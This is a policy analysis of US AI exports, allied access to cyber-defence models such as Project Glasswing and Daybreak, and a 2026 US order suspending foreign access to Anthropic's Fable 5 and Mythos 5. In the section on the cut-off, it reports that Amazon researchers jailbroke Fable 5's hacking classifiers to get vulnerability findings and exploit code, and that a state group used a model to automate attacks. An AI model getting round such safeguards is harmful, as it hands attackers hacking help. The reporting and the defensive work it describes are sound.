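### How widely people use Chinese models

In the weeks after its release in early 2025, DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets, including Brazil and India. The Carnegie Endowment reported that it had more than 125 million downloads by July. But the app connects to DeepSeek's own servers, so its popularity is not evidence that American chips abroad are helping China.

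In estimates published in January 2026, Microsoft put DeepSeek's market share highest in China (89%), Belarus (56%), Cuba (49%) and Russia (43%). It also estimated that Africans used DeepSeek at two to four times the rate of people in other regions. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in those four countries, which fits the argument that China wins customers where the United States does not sell, although US export promotion would have done little to change the outcome in Cuba.

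On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American models at about 16%, according to researchers from MIT and Hugging Face. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because software often downloads the same model repeatedly and a single copy on a busy server can answer millions of people. They are a better measure of which models programmers choose to build on. All these figures predate Kimi K3 and the other Chinese releases of 2026.

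Price is the most obvious reason to choose a Chinese product. Carnegie cites estimates that Chinese digital products cost up to 30 to 40% less than foreign competitors' products, and that Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40% less than American ones. With an open-weight model, the user pays only for computing power. Some of the discount comes from tens of billions of dollars in state support for companies such as Huawei, and some from price wars between Chinese companies selling similar products.

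Governments have other reasons to choose open-weight models. They can run one in a local data centre without sharing citizens' records with a foreign company, and no foreign government can take away their copy. They can also train it further on local laws or languages. Alibaba says its Qwen3 models support 119 languages and dialects, including Bengali, Burmese and Urdu, whereas Meta's Llama 4 covers 12. Carnegie doubts the real difference is that large, but notes that even an exaggerated claim shows Alibaba is more interested in these customers.

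### What America keeps when the model is Chinese

Supporters of chip exports can reply that the United States still gets most of the benefit. American companies sell the chips and often the cloud service, and the US government keeps some control over both. How much the United States benefits and controls depends on how a customer gets the model.

| A Brazilian company uses | American companies are paid for | A Chinese developer is paid | Washington could withdraw |
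|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon's cloud | Chips, cloud and model | Nothing | The whole service |
| DeepSeek on Amazon's cloud | Chips and cloud | At most a licence fee | The cloud service, but not the weights |
| Kimi K3 on its own Nvidia chips | Chips | At most a licence fee | Future chips |
| DeepSeek's own app | At most some of the chips | For the service | Nothing directly |

The reply is convincing on revenue. A Brazilian company that runs Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips is a much better customer for the United States than one that uses DeepSeek's own service. Free Chinese models may even help companies that only sell chips or cloud services, since they give customers a reason to rent more computing power. But OpenAI and Anthropic lose the sale, and their revenue pays for frontier models.

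It is less convincing on influence. If Amazon had to stop serving a country, customers there who use Claude through its cloud would lose the model, while those using DeepSeek could move its weights to another provider. The DeepSeek customers might still struggle to find enough chips, so Washington would keep some leverage over them, but less than over customers who depend on American technology at every layer.

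Owning a copy of the AI model they use can make cautious buyers more willing to choose American chips. Suppose a buyer will choose American technology only if the yearly chance of a cut-off is below 10%. If owning a copy of its model halves what it would lose in a cut-off, it will accept a chance of up to 20%. A government that distrusts Washington may therefore be more willing to buy Nvidia chips because it can run a Chinese model on them.

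Exporting chips does not give the United States influence over the AI that runs on them. In *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, the America First Policy Institute expects American standards for developing and using AI to spread with the technology. That seems reasonable for data-centre security, which Washington can require in a licence, but a chip does not affect what a chatbot tells a student about Taiwan. Carnegie worries that Chinese models could shape opinion through small design choices, even after users have downloaded and modified the models.

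Offering foreign buyers a good American open-weight model, which they could host and modify as freely as a Chinese one, would be simpler than banning them from running Chinese models on American chips. With a ban, Washington would have to explain why a Kenyan company may not offer a model that Amazon sells. The ban would also make American hardware less attractive in the markets where the United States is competing for customers.

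### What poorer countries need

In July 2025 Carnegie criticised Washington for concentrating its promotion on "a handful of wealthy dictatorships", especially the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It recommended focusing more on large emerging markets and prioritising cloud services and models over chips. The Qatari deal, which would supply 300,000 chips to a country of about three million people, suggests that priorities have not changed much.

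A poorer country usually has more modest needs. Suppose a health ministry wants an assistant for nurses in rural clinics. It needs a model that understands the local languages, an application that works on cheap phones, and people to train the nurses and fix mistakes. It can rent computing power as needed. Ten thousand chips of its own would mostly sit idle, and the ministry would have to find electricity and engineers for them.

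Carnegie reports that Africa and Latin America have almost no AI computing hubs, and that Nigeria, with over 19,000 technology start-ups, had no full-scale data centre from a big American cloud company, only a limited Amazon site in Lagos. It wants new data centres in these countries to come with applications for health care, education or public administration, so that the host country has a use for them from the start. In return, Washington would ask for a few specific commitments, such as secure data centres, matching export controls and the removal of Chinese network equipment from sensitive systems.

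The five-layer package in the American programme could suit this kind of customer, since it includes applications as well as hardware. But CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes similar "AI in a box" packages that Huawei and Alibaba already market to less technically advanced countries. The companies say these combine Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud and ready-trained models. A clinic assistant would need only a small system, which China can supply despite its chip shortage.

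Finance may decide many of these contests. Chinese state banks offer loans with few explicit political conditions and have historically accepted a high risk of default, though mounting debts may now be making them more careful. The American agencies that could compete, the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, had less money and stricter rules when Carnegie wrote. Carnegie proposed raising the corporation's lending limit and dropping rigid income thresholds. The export programme can refer sellers to these agencies but cannot require the agencies to lend.

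Carnegie also advises Washington to tolerate some Chinese technology in the countries it supplies. Brazil and Indonesia already buy from both sides and are unlikely to stop. Carnegie warns that if the United States insisted on exclusivity, it might have to settle for smaller customers such as Costa Rica and Uruguay.

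## What allied access adds to collective defence

Supplying allies with AI can make the United States safer even if no American company profits and no Chinese company was competing for the sale. Allies link their military networks, buy software from the same suppliers and share their plans, so a spy who breaks into one ally's computers may learn the others' secrets. Civilian systems are linked too. In 2017 Russian military hackers hid destructive code in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the code soon disabled computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drugmaker Merck.

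Better security in Ukraine or Denmark therefore protects Americans, whether or not those countries keep buying American technology. People who want to sell AI for influence have to show that customers will stay, while the shared-defence argument only requires that allies have the tools long enough to repair their systems.

### The defenders' head start

Many cyberattacks begin with a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the programmer never intended. In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, CERT-EU, the team that handles cyber emergencies for EU institutions, ranks vulnerabilities in internet-facing software as the most damaging way into those institutions' systems for the second year running.

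The newest models find such flaws faster than most human specialists. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla, testing Claude Mythos Preview, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Britain's AI Security Institute said Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

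*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that frontier AI could speed up both attack and defence. If defenders get the best models some months before attackers, they can find and repair flaws that attackers would otherwise exploit. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) calls this period a "defender's window".

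The window may be short compared with the time repairs take. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, the developer has to write a fix (a "patch"), and every user has to install it. Anthropic found that developers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had discovered, though by convention they have 90 days before the finder makes it public. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 45% of IT service providers surveyed by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took over three months to patch critical systems. The example below assumes that finding and confirming a flaw takes a month.

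| Months | Fast repair | Slow repair |
|---|---|---|
| Find and confirm the flaw | 1 | 1 |
| Write the patch | 0.5 | 3 |
| Install it everywhere | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 2.5 | 7 |
| Total if access comes two months late | 4.5 | 9 |

With a six-month head start, the fast organisation can wait two months for access and still finish in time, while the slow one is too late even with immediate access. A delay matters most to organisations in between. One that needs five months would finish in time with immediate access but not after a two-month wait.

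Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first of these models, in early April 2026. If Chinese developers are still six to eight months behind, they should reach its level between October and December, so defenders' head start may already be ending. Each stronger American model gives defenders a new head start, and allies lose part of it whenever they have to wait for access.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

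Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 because it considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly. It gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, for defensive work only. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. By 22 May the members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000, 400 of them serious.

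Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join the project after meeting Anthropic's security requirements. Many run power, water, health or communications systems, or supply software to organisations that do. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, citing an unnamed source: eight NATO members in Europe and North America, plus Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Switzerland. The list omits Poland, the Baltic states and Ukraine, all prominent targets for Russian hackers, though NATO itself told CPO Magazine or other outlets that it would join. ENISA was admitted after intense lobbying by Brussels, according to Outsourcing Today's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*.

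OpenAI's Daybreak, launched in May, is larger and has looser entry rules. Verified defenders in its "Blue" tier get OpenAI's ordinary models for common security work, while approved organisations in the "Red" tier get specialised models for more sensitive tasks.

| | Project Glasswing | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September |
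| Allied public bodies | NATO, ENISA, South Korea's internet security agency | NATO, ENISA, agencies in France, Germany and Poland, Ukraine's digital ministry |
| Permitted use | Defence only | Authorised security work |
| Largest subsidy | Up to $100 million in credits | $1 billion in access, training and support, starting in the United States |

In September OpenAI said it planned to extend its $1 billion offer to partner countries within weeks. The offer is credit for OpenAI's own products, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out, and OpenAI wants customers to use it within six months. A foreign water company that builds its security around Daybreak may face a large bill when the credit runs out.

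#### What allies have done with the models

NATO's central institutions use up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. If a line of code takes about ten tokens, that is enough to read 30 billion lines. NATO uses the models heavily, but the amount of use is little evidence of how much safer its networks are.

*NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) gives more useful results. ENISA found four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. ENISA and CERT-EU also reviewed 27 software projects with models from several companies. The projects' maintainers checked 88 of the reported problems and confirmed 95% as real. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, helped find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers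 directed the models, tested the findings on real devices and confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stopped the attacks they had seen.

The MikroTik case is the best example of allied access helping other countries, since anyone with the affected equipment can install the fixes. These numbers are far smaller than the 10,000 flaws that Glasswing's first members found, and some of the allied agencies might have found the same flaws without the newest models. But fixing flaws is now harder than finding them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Most reports were still within the 90-day limit, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

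Allied experts can therefore help most by checking findings, as the Polish team did, and by writing patches. An ally that only submits more reports makes the queue longer. In July, ENISA (2026) recommended moving resources from finding flaws to prioritising and fixing them. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project helps maintainers turn findings into fixes, and ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reports that more than 30 open-source projects have joined, including Python and cURL.

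Allied access also makes American espionage harder. US agencies have tested Mythos for espionage as well as defence, and a flaw that an ally repairs can no longer help them break into a rival's computers. Rivals also benefit from the patches because they use much of the same software. The United States and its allies gain overall only if they have more to lose from shared flaws than to gain from exploiting them. That seems likely, because their hospitals, banks and armed forces depend so heavily on software.

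### NATO and AUKUS

Before NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, European allies were asking for wider access to the strongest cyber models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to run evaluations at first. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could have every capability available to adversaries if they moved first. The official agenda was expected to barely mention the subject.

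By November NATO had at least some of the access its members had wanted. At Crossed Swords, an exercise run by a NATO-affiliated cyber centre in Estonia, participants used Daybreak to build and test AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on keeping humans in charge. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI helped. Cyber operations can include attacks, so this cooperation may go further than repairing allied software. NATO's access still depends on a company admitting it to a programme, because the NATO treaty gives members no right to American models.

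AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, provides a more formal basis for cooperation. Its first part will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The second, "Pillar Two", covers joint development of advanced military technology, including AI, quantum computing and drones. Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out*, complained that the United States had left its partners out of the Genesis Mission, a programme that opens the Energy Department's supercomputers to AI research. All 24 organisations that signed agreements with the department in December 2025 were American. The order creating the programme sets out how American companies can take part but has only one sentence on cooperation with foreign partners, "to the extent appropriate".

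Sofi uses the example of a model that interprets sonar and recommends when to fire. Britain or Australia could train one on its own supercomputer, but Britain's next very large machine is not due until 2027. They could also use a commercial cloud, with special security arrangements for each project, but Australia's top-secret Amazon cloud is also due in 2027. Sofi would instead extend the agreements used by American companies to cover the AUKUS governments. Australia would keep control of any model trained on its submarine data, and the two governments would approve priority projects in advance.

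Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so Sofi overstates the shortage of computing power when he says the necessary machines exist almost exclusively in the Energy Department's laboratories. Allies lack a place to combine secret data from several countries under rules that all of them trust, and access to the machines alone would not provide one. The United States and Australia do not recognise each other's security clearances, so researchers need vetting twice, and Australians worry about losing control of their data.

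Sofi also cites the Manhattan Project, which brought allied scientists to Los Alamos to help build the atomic bomb. But the example also supports the opposing case, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team there, passed secrets about the bomb to the Soviet Union.

### The risk of adding users

Every organisation with access to a restricted model has employees whom a spy can recruit and passwords that a hacker can steal. An intruder could use the model to look for flaws in American systems, or steal an ally's list of unpatched flaws. The intruder could also use the account for distillation, which means training another model on the restricted model's outputs. Adding users increases the risk that someone steals the model's weights much less if those users reach the model only over the internet.

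The chance of at least one leak rises quickly with the number of users. Suppose each organisation has an independent 1% chance a year of letting an intruder in. The chance of at least one intrusion a year is about 39% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. The operators of a programme of Glasswing's present size should therefore expect leaks and be ready to detect them and cut off the affected account.

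In the same example, excluding allies looks less useful, because adding ten allied agencies to the 200 organisations would raise the chance of a leak by about one percentage point and the expected number of leaks from 2 to 2.1 a year. The risk varies between organisations, but nationality doesn't predict it well. France's national cyber agency is probably harder to break into than an American water utility with two IT staff, and OpenAI is deliberately giving access to such utilities.

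*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving users different levels of access. A developer can vet experts, control where they use a model, and remove safeguards only for those who need them removed. RUSI objects that nobody has agreed who should set the levels, by what published criteria, or how an excluded organisation could appeal. It also worries that attention to the most advanced models will distract organisations from basic protections against stolen passwords and deceptive emails.

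Matthew Ferren, who previously worked on military cyber strategy at the Defense Department, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that two reports drove the White House to restrict Anthropic's models in June. One was that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models, and the other was that users had found ways round the safeguards on public models in a few cases. The safeguard failures are a weak argument for excluding allies from a vetted programme, because anyone could use the public models. The unauthorised access is a better argument, though it applies to American members as well.

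Anthropic had said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. Attackers were already misusing weaker models. RUSI recalls that in late 2025, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. The case shows that attackers can do a good deal with weaker models and might do much more harm with a stronger one.

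#### Is some leakage worth it?

Ferren thinks the United States should get these tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers obtain them too. China will eventually have similar models whatever Washington does, so a leak gives it access a few months early. Denying allies access leaves their systems unrepaired during those months. He says wide access is like open-source software and bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Both reveal some weaknesses to attackers but help far more people fix them.

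The comparison with bug bounties is only partly convincing. A bug-bounty hunter usually reports a few flaws at a time, while a model can find thousands before anyone has patched the first hundred. A leak during that backlog could be very damaging, and a few months' early access would matter a great deal to a country planning an attack in that time. Ferren's argument is strongest for organisations that can repair systems many people depend on, such as ENISA and CERT Polska, and for access over the internet that a developer can monitor and cancel. It is much weaker as a case for releasing the same model to everyone or giving an ally a copy of the weights.

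Someone also has to pay for allied access. Ferren expects publicly traded AI companies to have more trouble justifying large subsidies, and wants the US government to provide targeted funding when they do. Poorly funded allied agencies would also struggle to pay for access once the free credits ran out.

Ferren also supports tighter controls on China's access to advanced chips. If those controls slow Chinese developers, allied defenders have more time to repair their systems. In the earlier example, two extra months would be enough to save the slow organisation, but only if it had received the model at the beginning.

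## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to US models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night nobody could use it. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered only to members of Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic employees. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

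Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using. The order treated Britain and Russia alike, which makes it the clearest test so far of whether allies can rely on American AI.

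### Why the government acted

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems) that block requests for help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get past such safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had some reason to take the warning seriously.

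David Sacks, giving the administration's side, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Sacks also said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem, and Amodei argued in the calls that the jailbreak was narrow.

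Officials were also worried about China. A couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without needing the threat. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the Amazon jailbreak, but Semafor could not find out what the suspicion was based on.

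If officials believed all this, it was reasonable to stop the model before investigating, because an attacker can use a working jailbreak immediately and the government can restore a model later, as it did here.

But the known facts about the jailbreak do not suggest an emergency. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find some software flaws, and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Kimi is open-source, so on this evidence the order kept nothing from China that China did not already have.

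Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but independent security experts made much the same argument. Anthropic also says that Commerce's own testing centre, CAISI, considers both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders cannot rule out that officials knew of something worse than the Amazon report.

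Some critics suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had been in dispute with the company for months over military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the government was singling out Anthropic or being extremely hawkish about security. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and officials said they had left other companies alone because no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. A week after the order, Trump said he did not see Anthropic as a security threat and thought it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

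The motive for the cut-off matters to allies because it affects how they can protect themselves. An ally can stop chips from leaking to China, but it can do nothing about a quarrel between Washington and an American company. Axios's sources attributed much of this quarrel to poor communication and clashing personalities.

### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Commerce had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler said that other departments review licence applications but do not have to review these letters, and that they did not review this one.

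Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One restricts exports that could help military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The first is an odd basis for cutting off civilians in allied countries such as Canada. Lutnick did not explain how military intelligence might use the models, and Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* notes that he did not mention cybersecurity.

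It is also unclear whether a foreigner who types a question and reads the answer has received an export. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a French engineer in California a copy of a model's weights would probably count. But an ordinary user never sees the weights, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS had also long treated cloud computing as outside its rules, which let Chinese companies rent American chips abroad until November.

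Commerce could reply that a model's answers give away some of the technology, because a rival can use them for distillation. But *Harvard Law Review* points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

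Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought export law might cover answers that help someone build controlled hacking tools, but that a ban on all foreign use would need more justification. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, said the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

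These doubts did not protect anyone's access. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic obeyed the same evening while objecting in public. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew it a week later. An ally that relies on American courts to keep a model running would have to do without it during the case.

### Allies and experts respond

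Britain asked for an exemption that weekend, but a source quoted by the Telegraph put its chances at zero, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026) reports that a US official called exempting any country, even a member of the G7 group of rich democracies, "completely illogical".

The official's objection to an exemption was reasonable for Fable 5. If the danger was a jailbreak in a public model, a hacker could exploit it as easily through a British account as through any other, including an American one. Export law was a poor tool for this danger because it applies only to foreigners. The order stopped American hackers only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. An exemption would have made more sense for Mythos 5, whose users were organisations that Anthropic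 had already vetted.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded on 14 June, while visiting Ireland on his way to the G7 summit. He told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, but "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Gillies, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks*). He wanted Canada and others to build more of their own AI and use a wider range of suppliers. In a speech in Dublin, he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe made a similar argument, comparing AI to electricity and warning that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

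#### The talks at Evian

The G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegations talked to Lutnick about letting "trusted partners" use the restricted models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. The difference matters for reliability because if Washington approved whole countries, Britain could plan on having access and choose for itself which hospitals or banks needed it most. If Washington approved companies one at a time, Washington would make that choice.

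Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron led the talks and met Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The White House said it had "an open line of communication with our allies". At a lunch on the last day, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced nothing binding.

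The European Union then raised the matter directly with Washington. ENISA had lost the access Anthropic had given it, so the EU now had to ask the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

#### The experts' letter

On 14 June, dozens of security experts, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, they argued that models like Mythos are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the jailbreak had only let users review code for mistakes. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they also complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

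The letter's two main points are in slight tension. If Fable 5 was not much better than its rivals, defenders could switch to GPT-5.5 and lose little. If it was much better, losing it hurt defenders more, but its misuse would also be more dangerous. The letter is more convincing about the particular jailbreak, which gave users nothing they could not get from other models.

Members of Congress objected mainly to the procedure. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter asking when officials had first raised the problem with Anthropic, whether they had given the company a chance to fix it, and what would persuade them to lift the order. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, later complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies.

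### Who got access back

Commerce reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the partners were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all in the United States. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models.

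| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved US companies and agencies | 1 July | From 26 June |
| Other US members of Project Glasswing | 1 July | Still waiting on 30 June |
| Foreign members of Project Glasswing | 1 July | Still waiting on 30 June |
| The public, in any country | 1 July | Never had access |

The usual figure of 18 days describes the controls on Fable 5 fairly well, but it understates how long allied cyber defenders were without Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that the two models no longer needed an export licence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. But Anthropic said it was still working with the government on when to readmit its foreign partners. The EU was still discussing access to Mythos in early July, though it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

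The first step in restoring access is also stronger evidence about allies' status than the original order. On 12 June, allies lost access along with everyone else, as a side effect of a rule aimed at all foreigners. Two weeks later, officials had time to choose which vetted organisations would get the model back first, and they chose only American ones.

#### What Anthropic agreed to

According to Lutnick, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks in its models, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on releasing future models. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to powerful new models for testing, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for government research.

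It had already trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8, so foreign customers regained access to a slightly less useful product.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure. The scale could help allies predict when a model might become unavailable, but only if Washington agreed to follow it.

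Commerce can impose the same controls again. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the department kept the power to withdraw access whenever it chooses, and nothing in Kessler's testimony suggests that a second letter would need more consultation than the first. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that AI developers had learned BIS could restrict who gets their models.

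### What the shutdown cost

The immediate damage was probably small. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. They had had it for only three days, and most could return to the model they had used the week before. Suppose a customer values Fable 5 at 100 a year and Opus 4.8 at 90. A customer who goes without Fable 5 for 18 days loses about 0.5 (10 × 18/365), plus the work of switching. That is far less than the loss of 200 in the earlier example of a buyer choosing between American and Chinese systems.

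Europe also continued to cooperate with Washington. In late June, while the order was still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI. They would probably not have joined if they had concluded that the United States was no longer a tolerable partner.

The risk looks greater for buyers planning several years ahead, because by then their software may depend on a particular model, and a future order could cover more than two models. Lutnick could easily have listed every model Anthropic sells. Customers could respond to an order like that by moving to OpenAI, but an order covering all American developers would leave them with European or Chinese models.

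Multinational companies have a further problem because the order applied to people based on their nationality as well as their location. Even a company with no office abroad could have a compliance problem if it employed a German engineer in Texas. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to find out which of their users were foreign nationals and which of their systems might call the restricted models automatically.

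Nobody has shown how much the episode changed what foreign customers buy. European politicians' complaints show that they were alarmed, but many of them already wanted more European AI. Earlier in June, before Fable 5 was released, the EU had announced plans to support its own AI industry.

### Washington and the customer lists

On 2 June, ten days before the cut-off order, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for testing new models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who would also get the model early. Administration officials later accused Anthropic of not honouring the 2 June order, although Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5.

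The voluntary system soon became hard to refuse. In late June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

By mid-July the government was also approving the members of Project Glasswing and Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a CNBC report on this, based on two people familiar with the matter. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. They could both be right, because companies are free to refuse but have known since the June cut-off that refusing might have consequences.

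In September companies were competing for places on the trusted-partner list without knowing much about how it worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. American companies were confused too, so the list was not simply a way of keeping foreigners out. But an American bank can ask its senator for help, while a Japanese bank has to go through its government or hope that the developer will argue its case.

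Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls so that all partners apply similar standards. That would also suit Washington if it wants allies to enforce the controls. But US officials so far seem to have treated "trusted partner" as a status they give to particular organisations, not as a role for allied governments in setting the rules.

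Access has grown for some allied bodies under this system. By November, NATO was using OpenAI's most advanced cyber models. But because access requires government approval, the White House can reduce it without issuing an export order.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

In late September, the White House asked developers not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before American testers had checked them. Britain had seemed about as unlikely as any country to be the target of such a request, because it belongs to the Five Eyes alliance and the institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release.

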